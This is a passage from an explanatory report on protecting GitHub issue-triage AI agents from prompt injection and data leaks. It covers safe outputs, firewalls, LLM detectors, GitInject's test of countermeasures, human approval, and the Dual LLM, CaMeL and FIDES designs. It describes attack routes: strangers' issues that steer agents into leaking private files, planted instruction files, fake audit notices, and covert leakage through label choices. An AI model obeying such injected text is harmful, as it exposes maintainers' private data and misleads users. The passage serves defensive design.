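Agentic Workflows never gives the agent permission to change anything on GitHub. To post a comment, the agent calls a tool that only records the request in a file. GitHub calls this arrangement safe outputs. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) describes what happens after the agent finishes:

1. The workflow passes the file to a separate job, which has the write permission that the agent lacks.
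2. The job checks that each request has the right format and that the agent hasn't exceeded the operator's limit for that type of action.
3. It cleans the text and removes links to sites that the operator hasn't approved.
4. It checks that the operator allows posts to the repository in question. Without such a rule, it accepts only the workflow's own repository.
5. If a request passes every check, the job carries it out.

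According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, the default settings let an agent with the comment action post one comment, on the issue that started the run, and let an agent with the label action add up to three labels. The operator should list the permitted labels, because otherwise the agent can apply any label.

With 32 permitted labels and at most three per issue, there are 5,489 possible choices, so each issue can leak about 12.4 bits. A stranger would need at least 20 issues to extract the 238-bit credential from the earlier example.

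Safe outputs control where and how often the agent posts, but they don't check whether ordinary text is private. In the support-agent example, the reply containing the dummy line would pass every check because it is one comment with no links, on the issue that started the run. GitHub accepts a version of this risk, noting that an agent may produce inappropriate content that looks legitimate and stays within the limits. The private README in GitLost leaked through such a comment.

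The October 2026 version of the specification describes a further control aimed at this gap. By default, it restricts the flow of private data to public repositories and logs. Operators can opt out, except in strict mode. GitHub rates the control's effectiveness as high, but it is assessing its own design. The specification applies the restriction to "private workflows", so it isn't clear whether it covers a workflow in a public repository that reads a private one, as in GitLost.

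### The firewall and the second model

The agent could also bypass the posting job by sending data directly to another website. GitHub's firewall routes the agent's web traffic through a proxy that allows only sites on the operator's list. The operator has to find out which sites the job needs, such as package registries. Removing unapproved links from comments stops leaks through image addresses.

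As the earlier cases showed, the firewall can't stop a leak through GitHub itself or through an approved site such as Hugging Face.

Before the posting job runs, another job uses a model to check the agent's proposed output for signs of an attack. By default, this is the same AI engine that runs the agent, with a different prompt. GitHub's *Threat Detection* lists three things the check looks for: prompt injection, leaked secrets and harmful code changes. If it finds any of them, or if the check itself fails, the workflow stops without posting. The project pays for the check on each run that proposes output, and a false alarm blocks a legitimate reply.

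GitHub uses "secrets" to mean things like API keys and passwords, so this check is less suited to catching a line from a private document, which looks like neither. The checking model receives the proposed output, any code changes and the workflow's prompt, but it can't look at the repositories, so it can't tell that a quoted README is private unless one of those inputs mentions it. Using the same engine for the agent and the checker also makes it more likely that wording which misleads the agent will mislead the checker. GitHub's documentation gives no detection rate.

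### GitInject's test of the countermeasures

Isbarov and colleagues measured how well several workflow-level controls stop attacks and how they affect ordinary code review. They ran nine attacks and five review tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or noticing outdated documentation, under eight configurations, repeating each one five times per configuration.

| Configuration | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
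|---|---|---|
| No defence | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| No stored checkout credentials | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 |
| Restricted tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 |
| Markdown files removed from the copied repository | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| Author filter | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 |
| Agent can comment but not merge | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Three-part stack: no stored credentials, restricted tools, no Markdown files | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 |
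| Three-part stack plus author filter | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 |

**All nine attacks came through pull requests.** The researchers left out their two attacks through issues because every configuration here governs how the workflow handles pull requests, so these results don't show how well the configurations would protect a triage agent. The paper's remedy for issues is the author filter on Cline's trigger, which the researchers analysed but did not test.

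Turning off stored checkout credentials is the easiest choice. This one-line change stopped three attacks without causing any tasks to fail. The researchers recommend it for every project that uses GitHub's checkout step, with or without an AI agent.

Restricting the agent's tools blocked the tested credential thefts, including the theft of Gemini's model key. It didn't stop the four attacks that persuaded a reviewer to overlook a flaw, because those attacks don't need a shell. The restriction also broke one task that had a legitimate need for the shell.

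Removing Markdown files stops a contributor from planting a CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md file, but it may not work for long because vendors keep adding other places for instructions. Gemini CLI, for example, loads custom commands from files in a different format. A filter that removes only Markdown would miss those files, though the researchers didn't test them.

The three-part stack still allowed two attacks. One used a fake audit notice in the pull request's description to get a flawed change approved, and the other ran up the project's model charges. Adding the author filter blocked both by excluding outsiders' contributions from review.

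Removing the agent's permission to merge changes stopped none of the attacks, because the agent could still post a credential or a misleading review. An operator worried about leaks should therefore check what an agent can publish as well as what it can change.

The utility scores are rough because each task is worth a fifth of the total. The author filter lost only one of the five tasks, which probably understates the loss for a project that gets most of its contributions from outsiders. The attack scores apply only to these nine attacks, and an attacker who knew about the stack could design others.

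### Warnings, detectors and secret scanners

Other defences try to recognize an attack by its wording or a leak by its content. They are useful as partial layers, but none of them firmly limits what the agent can do.

Microsoft recommends a system prompt that states which text is untrusted, tells the agent never to treat that text as instructions, and names the one job the agent should do. This takes almost no effort. Microsoft expects it to make the agent more predictable and to block simple attacks, but doesn't say how much it helps. The warning works only if the model follows it. Isbarov and colleagues instead study workflow controls, which apply whatever the model outputs.

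An injection detector checks text before the model reads it, or checks the model's output afterwards. As an invented example, suppose a model obeys 1% of malicious issues and a detector misses 20% of those. If the two failures were independent, 0.2% of malicious issues would succeed, and 100 attempts would give an 18% chance of at least one leak, compared with 63% without the detector. Real failures are unlikely to be independent, because the same polite request can get past both the model and the detector, as may have happened in GitLost.

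Secret scanners look for known credentials or for text shaped like one. GitHub rates its masking of registered secrets as highly effective, but pattern-based scanning as only medium because unfamiliar formats get past it. GitHub's scanner missed the credentials in both Microsoft's and Guan's tests. A scanner can still catch an accidental leak, such as an agent quoting an error message that contains a key, but it won't catch someone's salary or an unreleased plan.

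### Human approval

A maintainer can approve the agent's run before it starts, or approve its output before it appears. Withholding approval from a run prevents even the attacks that only cost money, but granting it leaves the agent as exposed as it would be without the control, so Isbarov and colleagues don't give this control a score. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* reports that GitHub now asks for approval selectively, holding runs that look suspicious.

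The person approving a run also needs to see the text the agent will read. They can miss an instruction that is hidden in the issue or added after approval. For example, a stranger might file a harmless issue, wait for a maintainer to mark it as safe, and then add an instruction. If the agent fetches the issue after that edit, it reads the new version.

GitHub's integrity filter lets a maintainer admit a stranger's issue by applying a chosen label. The label applies to the issue, not to a particular version of its text, and GitHub doesn't explain what happens if the author edits the issue later. An operator can reduce the risk by saving the text when the maintainer approves it and giving the agent only that copy. A workflow that removes the label after every edit would also help, although an agent that has already started could still read the edited text.

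Approving output avoids this problem, because the maintainer judges what the agent wrote. In July 2026, GitHub (2026) added an issue panel where a person can accept or decline an agent's proposed changes. The agent rates its confidence in each change, and GitHub applies high-confidence changes automatically. This saves work when the ratings reflect the agent's actual uncertainty, but an agent following a stranger's instructions might give a harmful change a high rating.

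The panel also might not catch a leak. GitHub's *about automation rationale and approvals* describes it as covering labels, types, fields, assignments and closing. Comments aren't on that list, so a reply containing private text would apparently be posted without review.

Approval also works badly when people give it out of habit. Choosing "always allow" after reviewing one comment approves every later comment, including those influenced by issues that nobody has written yet. Approval will work better if the agent asks for it only at the few steps that matter, rather than at every step. Each request should show the whole comment, its destination and the files the agent opened.

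### A triage agent without private files

The support agent in the earlier example needed only the user guide and the list of known bugs to answer questions, but it could also open `private-notes.txt`. A redesigned agent can do the same job, and label issues too, without access to anything private.

The maintainers first move the guide and the bug list into the public repository. They leave the private notes where they were, and the workflow stops copying files from private storage onto the runner. If a question needs the notes, the agent applies a `needs-maintainer` label and a person answers it.

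In GitHub's Agentic Workflows, the main settings might look like this:

```
on:
  issues:
    types: [opened]
user-rate-limit:
  max-runs-per-window: 5
  window: 60
permissions:
  contents: read
  issues: read
tools:
  github:
    allowed-repos: ["example/notes-app"]
    min-integrity: none
safe-outputs:
  add-comment:
    max: 1
  add-labels:
    allowed: [bug, question, needs-maintainer]
    max: 1
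```

Anyone can start the workflow by filing an issue, and the rate limit limits the cost of a flood of issues. The agent can read one public repository and can request one comment and one of three labels. A separate job adds them to the issue that started the run.

The operator also needs to make some choices outside these settings:

- The workflow uses only the token GitHub creates for each job, and the checkout step doesn't store it.
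- The model key stays in the proxy, and no other workflow uses it.
- The agent has no shell or web tool, since it needs neither to answer from the guide.
- The workflow copies only the project's main branch, so a stranger can't supply an operator-level file.
- The project's release workflow doesn't use a cache. OWASP's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet*, from a non-profit that publishes security guidance, recommends this for all publishing workflows, and it would have closed the probable route in the Cline attack.

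Suppose the stranger files issue 41 again and the model obeys it. The agent reads the issue and the list of known bugs, then requests `private-notes.txt`. The harness returns an error because the file isn't on the runner. The agent posts its advice about accented letters, perhaps adding that it couldn't find the file. The notes don't leak, even though the model tried to follow the stranger's instructions.

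This agent meets Meta's Rule of Two because it has no access to private data, though it still reads untrusted text and communicates externally. A stranger can still get it to apply the wrong label or post false advice under the project's name. The settings also go against GitHub's advice to review the output of an agent that reads everyone's issues. Skipping review seems reasonable here because a maintainer can delete a bad comment or change a label, but can't reliably take back a published secret. A project whose users might act on harmful advice before anyone notices, such as one that makes medical software, should hold replies for review.

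Under the redesign, the maintainers have to answer the questions that need the private notes and read the list of known bugs before publishing it. An entry that describes an unfixed security flaw belongs with the private notes.

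## Can an agent be designed so that untrusted text cannot cause a leak?

The redesigned support agent can't leak the private notes because it can't open them. Some agents need both private data and strangers' text for the same job, such as one that checks an internal repository before answering a public bug report. Researchers who have designed systems for these agents assume that any model reading hostile text may follow the instructions in it, so they use ordinary software to limit what the model can do.

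### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing the work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's instructions and requests tool calls, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, called the controller, runs the tools and passes material between the models.

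The controller stores untrusted text under a name, such as `$VAR1`, and shows the privileged model only the name. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller saves it as `$VAR1`. The privileged model then requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The quarantined model writes the summary, the controller saves it as `$VAR2`, and the privileged model tells the controller to display `$VAR2`. An instruction in the email can distort the summary, but the model that reads the instruction can't call a tool.

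Willison makes one exception, for cases where the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed list of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is on the list and pass it to the privileged model. An issue agent could choose labels this way.

He also called his proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. An attacker could also use a summary to persuade the person reading it to paste private data into the attacker's website.

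*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains a more basic gap that researchers at Google DeepMind later found. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. The quarantined model extracts Bob's address and the document's name from the meeting notes. If an attacker has written in the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address instead. The document then goes to the attacker, even though the privileged model's plan is still correct.

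The support agent would have the same gap. The privileged model could plan to read issue 41, have the quarantined model name the file the reporter needs, open that file, and post a reply based on it. If the quarantined model follows the stranger's instructions and names `private-notes.txt`, the controller opens it and the private line ends up in the comment, even though the privileged model never saw the stranger's text. The design protects the order of the steps (control flow) but not the values that pass between them (data flow).

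### Patterns that suit issues

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue that agents that can do any task are unlikely to offer reliable security guarantees while they depend on current language models. They therefore propose narrower agents, designed so that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger any harmful action.

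They describe six patterns, including Willison's. Four of the others could work for issues as follows.

| Pattern | How an issue agent could use it | What a stranger can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks a prepared action, such as a label or a link to a help page, and never sees the result | Get the wrong label or link |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads the issue | Change what goes into a call, such as the text of a reply |
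| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each issue and answers yes or no, and a program combines the answers | Get a wrong answer about their own issue |
| Context minimization | The model turns the issue into a search of the documentation, and the harness deletes the issue before the model writes a reply | Influence which passages the search finds |

Map-reduce would have suited the request in the GitHub MCP demonstration, where the owner asked Claude to look through a project's open issues. A model without tools could have sorted each issue by type and urgency, so the planted issue could not have sent the agent into the private repositories.

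With plan-then-execute, a stranger can't add a step to the fixed plan. But if the plan already includes opening a private file and posting a reply, the stranger may still get the file's contents into the reply.

These patterns suit coding agents poorly. In the safest design Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found for them, a quarantined model reduces outside documentation to a strict list of a program's functions, for instance with names of at most 30 characters. An injection is unlikely to get through, but the list also leaves out every explanation and example. A bug report is almost entirely explanation, so an agent fixing the bug would lose most of the information it needs.

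### Labels for secrecy and trust

Information-flow control, which dates from the 1970s, addresses the data that these patterns let through. Software labels each piece of data with who may read it (confidentiality) and whether its source is trusted (integrity). When the agent combines data, the result takes the stricter label of each type.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker, in which Alex asks an agent to answer his email. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has asked about them. Only Alex and Priya may read Priya's email, and only Alex and Marco may read Marco's. Only someone allowed to read both emails may read a reply that draws on them. That leaves {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent must not send the reply to Marco.

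A language model can use anything in its input when it writes, and the harness can't detect which parts it used. The cautious solution is to give the model's output the strictest labels attached to anything it has read.

Microsoft's rule for the GitHub MCP attack follows from this. An agent whose input includes both untrusted text and private data may not post to a public channel. The stranger's issue is untrusted and the owner's other repositories are private, so the harness blocks the pull request. An agent that reads only public repositories, or posts only to private ones, can work without interruption.

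Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two separate rules instead:

- A consequential call may go ahead only if neither the decision to make it nor the values in it depend on untrusted data.
- Data may go to a channel only if everyone who can read the channel may read the data.

Microsoft's combined rule would not have prevented the screenshot leak described earlier. Those agents were acting on their own developers' requests, so their input was private but mostly trusted, and the rule would have let them post. The second of the two separate rules would have stopped them.

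### CaMeL: a plan written before the text arrives

CaMeL is the system that the Google DeepMind researchers built to close the gap in the dual-model pattern. They described it in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. The name stands for "capabilities for machine learning", where a capability is a tag on a value that records where it came from and who may read it. The system works in five steps, as Willison and *CaMeLoT* (2026) describe them:

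1. The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. A purpose-built interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When a step involves understanding untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model, which returns a value in a set form, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter tags every value. A value computed from others inherits their tags.
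5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tags on the values in the call and allows or denies it. The system can also ask the user.

For the support agent, the plan might look like this:

```
issue = read_issue(41)
name  = quarantined_model("Which file answers this?", issue)
page  = read_file(name)
reply = quarantined_model("Answer from this file", issue, page)
post_comment(41, reply)
```

The operator has labelled `private-notes.txt` as private, and the user guide and the list of known bugs as public. With these labels, the same program has two possible outcomes.

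| Value or call | An honest bug report | The stranger's request, obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| `issue` | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public |
| `name` | The list of known bugs | `private-notes.txt` |
| `page` | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, private |
| `reply` | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, private |
| `post_comment` | Allowed | Refused |

The harness lets the stranger choose the file but blocks the comment, because the comment is derived from the private notes and the public may not read it. This happens however the issue is worded. `page` counts as untrusted even when the maintainers wrote the file, because the stranger's text determined which file the agent opened.

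The CaMeL paper claims "strong guarantees against unintended actions and data exfiltration" and says the system "effectively solves" AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks that GitInject compared with live runs. It also says that prompt injection isn't fully solved. Someone has to write and maintain the policies, and frequent approval requests tire users out. Willison considers CaMeL the first credible defence that doesn't rely on more AI, but the policies make him nervous because he still struggles with Amazon's cloud permission system after two decades of working on application security.

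### FIDES: labels inside the agent loop

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES around the ordinary agent loop, so the model can still choose its next call after seeing a result. When a tool returns data, the harness compares the data's label with the conversation's current label. If the data's label is stricter, the harness stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. Otherwise the model sees the data itself.

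The model can pass a variable to a tool without reading it, or query a quarantined model about its contents. The model can also read the variable itself, but then the whole conversation takes on the stricter label and the policies may block later calls.

The system can limit the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, or to a fixed list, and record that limit in the label. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, too little to hold an instruction, so an operator may let the agent act on it even if the source is untrusted. A fixed list helps when the agent legitimately needs the issue to determine which file to read. The quarantined model could answer "user guide", "known bugs" or "neither", which is at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits, and the stranger who wrote the issue couldn't name any other file.

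The guarantee is a property called explicit secrecy. Imagine two copies of a project that differ only in their private files, and suppose the agent makes the same calls in both. Everything the public can see afterwards must then be identical. In symbols, if d₁ and d₂ are the two copies and g is the combined effect of the calls:

d₁ =ₚ d₂ implies g(d₁) =ₚ g(d₂)

where =ₚ means that the public parts match. The guarantee doesn't cover what an observer learns from which calls the agent made. An agent that reads a private file and then chooses between two public help articles could reveal one bit through its choice. Costa and colleagues say that preventing this as well would essentially mean forbidding any public action after the agent reads private data.

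The FIDES evaluation used AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks and 36 injection tasks, which cover four simulated settings: office work, travel booking, banking and the chat service Slack. The table compares FIDES with a basic agent that sees every result and with an agent that keeps all results in variables it can't open. The task figures are averages over the four settings, using OpenAI's GPT-4o with no attack.

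| Agent | Successful injections, no policy checks | Successful injections, policy checks | Tasks completed, no policy checks | Tasks completed, policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 152 | 0 | 84% | 42% |
| Variables only | 0 | 0 | 47% | 46% |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 | 61% | 50% |

The injection counts leave out cases that the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored. Even without policy checks, FIDES let through far fewer injections than the basic agent because it kept untrusted data in variables. The checks stopped the rest. With the variables, the checks also reduced task completion less, but FIDES with checks still completed 34 percentage points fewer tasks than the unprotected basic agent.

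OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, narrowed the gap. With policy checks on, FIDES with o1 had a task completion rate 16 points higher than the basic agent's, compared with 8 points higher for GPT-4o, and its score on the travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%. Many of GPT-4o's failures came from confusing variable names or making unnecessary calls, so models from 2026 would probably do better.

The zeros depend on labels that covered every attack in advance. AgentDojo has no labels, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. The test shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but an operator has to label data without knowing where the next attack will come from.

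### Systems in use in 2026

In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of a triage agent with the same three tools as the support agent, plus one that writes files. A stranger's issue leads the agent to open a file of credentials. The harness allows the read but marks the run as private. It then blocks `post_comment`, which accepts only public data, and asks a person whether to allow the call.

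In this sample, `read_file` labels every file private. Microsoft gives the agent that tool so it can quote source code in its replies, but with these labels a person would have to approve every such reply. A real project would need a label for each file or folder.

Other Microsoft and GitHub products have adopted parts of the idea. If the operator turns labeling on, GitHub's MCP server marks material from public repositories as public and untrusted, and material from private ones as private and trusted. Copilot CLI has an experimental mode that enforces rules based on these labels, but only for some of GitHub's tools and not yet for other MCP servers.

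GitHub's Agentic Workflows use similar labels, according to GitHub Next. An agent that reads a private repository carries a secrecy tag for it and may write only to places with the same tag. Enforcing this rule would have blocked the GitLost comment, because a public issue doesn't have that tag. But before Noma published GitLost, GitHub Next wrote that the workflows tracked secrecy without enforcing it and couldn't prevent leaks between repositories. The October specification described earlier adds a default restriction of this type.

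Researchers have also extended these designs. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, so that software can check a plan before running it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applies CaMeL to groups of agents that pass work to one another. *Agent libOS* (2026) applies labels to git, the program developers use to save and share code. Under its rules, permission to use a repository doesn't by itself allow an agent to upload a change that contains a secret.

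### When the labels are wrong

A label check depends on correct labels, and text in an issue agent can be mislabeled in several ways. Costa and colleagues assume that the user's messages are trusted, but many workflows paste the issue into the user turn. An operator who kept that assumption would label a stranger's text as trusted.

In Agent Framework, a tool without labels counts as trusted and public. If someone gives the support agent a new file-reading tool and forgets to label it, the agent can post whatever the tool returns. Microsoft is asking developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted by default. That would help against injected instructions, but the agent could still post the file if the tool had no confidentiality label.

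Labelling everything in a private repository as trusted is also risky, because the label covers tickets copied from customers' emails. When an agent reads such a ticket, its input is labelled trusted and private, so Microsoft's combined rule allows it to post that input publicly. A rule based on confidentiality alone would still block the post.

People can raise a label by accident too. GitHub has an optional setting that lets maintainers approve an issue with an emoji reaction, and by default a thumbs-up or a heart is enough. A maintainer who reacted only to thank the reporter would also make the harness trust the issue's text.

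Labels can also get lost. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) warns that "a flow-tracking guarantee holds only where the tracking reaches". Its example is CaMeL's own programming language, whose interpreter doesn't label a line that the program skips, although skipping it can reveal something about the value that caused the skip. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that features of Python, such as its error handling, make it hard to check a plan's data flow in advance. In *Agent libOS*, an agent with separate permission to run programs could start git directly and bypass the labelled version.

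Cai and Wen (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, point out that untrusted text can also influence an agent through paraphrase, the decisions it prompts and notes that the agent reads in a later session. Their tool, NeuroTaint, looks for all three. They report that it detected these flows much better than a FIDES-style tracker on 400 scenarios they wrote themselves. It analyzes records of past runs, so it can help an operator find a leak but can't stop one.

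### Decisions that a stranger can still influence

Limiting the quarantined model to a fixed list of answers stops it from passing on instructions, but an attacker can still influence which answer it picks. This does little harm when the choice is between "bug" and "question", but when it is between "approve" and "reject", the attacker can get what they want by changing a single bit, which FIDES treats as low-risk.

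Eight of the 43 attacks in the hidden-text census were attempts to forge this kind of verdict. Nakibly and Babo conclude that a model's verdict, such as a line clearing an issue for triage, should never open a security gate by itself. An operator can use the model's answer to sort issues into queues but leave approval to a maintainer or a check that doesn't read the issue.

In the dual-model pattern, CaMeL, and FIDES, a stranger's text can still shape a public reply, including by adding false statements, as long as the reply contains nothing private. Costa and colleagues don't count attacks that only change the wording of a message as successful injections. Such an attack could still do damage if a support agent gives advice under a project's name.

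### Useful work that the rules block

The tasks that FIDES fails under its policies often require the agent to follow instructions in untrusted text. Many of the banking tasks involve reading a file and carrying out its instructions, and the policy stops the agent because it can't distinguish a genuine bill from a planted one. Coding agents that work on strangers' issues face the same problem, since the issue is both the untrusted text and the assignment. In Microsoft's sample, an agent that has read an outsider's issue can't write to a file without a person's approval, even to fix a typo the outsider reported.

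Approval prompts leave the decision to people, who approve most requests. Labels should at least make the prompts rarer and more informative, because the harness can show which private file a reply draws on. An event-driven agent has nobody to ask, so when the harness refuses a call, the reporter gets no answer. A stranger could also cause a refusal deliberately, but doing so on their own issue achieves little.

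The problem is hardest for an agent that checks an internal repository to tell reporters whether a bug is fixed, because every useful answer comes from private data. The operator could make only a yes-or-no answer public. But if the same quarantined model reads both the issue and the repository, a stranger could try to make it answer a different question, such as whether a credential begins with a particular letter. At one bit per issue, leaking the 238-bit credential from the earlier example would take at least 238 issues. To prevent even this slow leak, the operator could have one model reduce the issue to a bug number and an ordinary program look up that bug's status.
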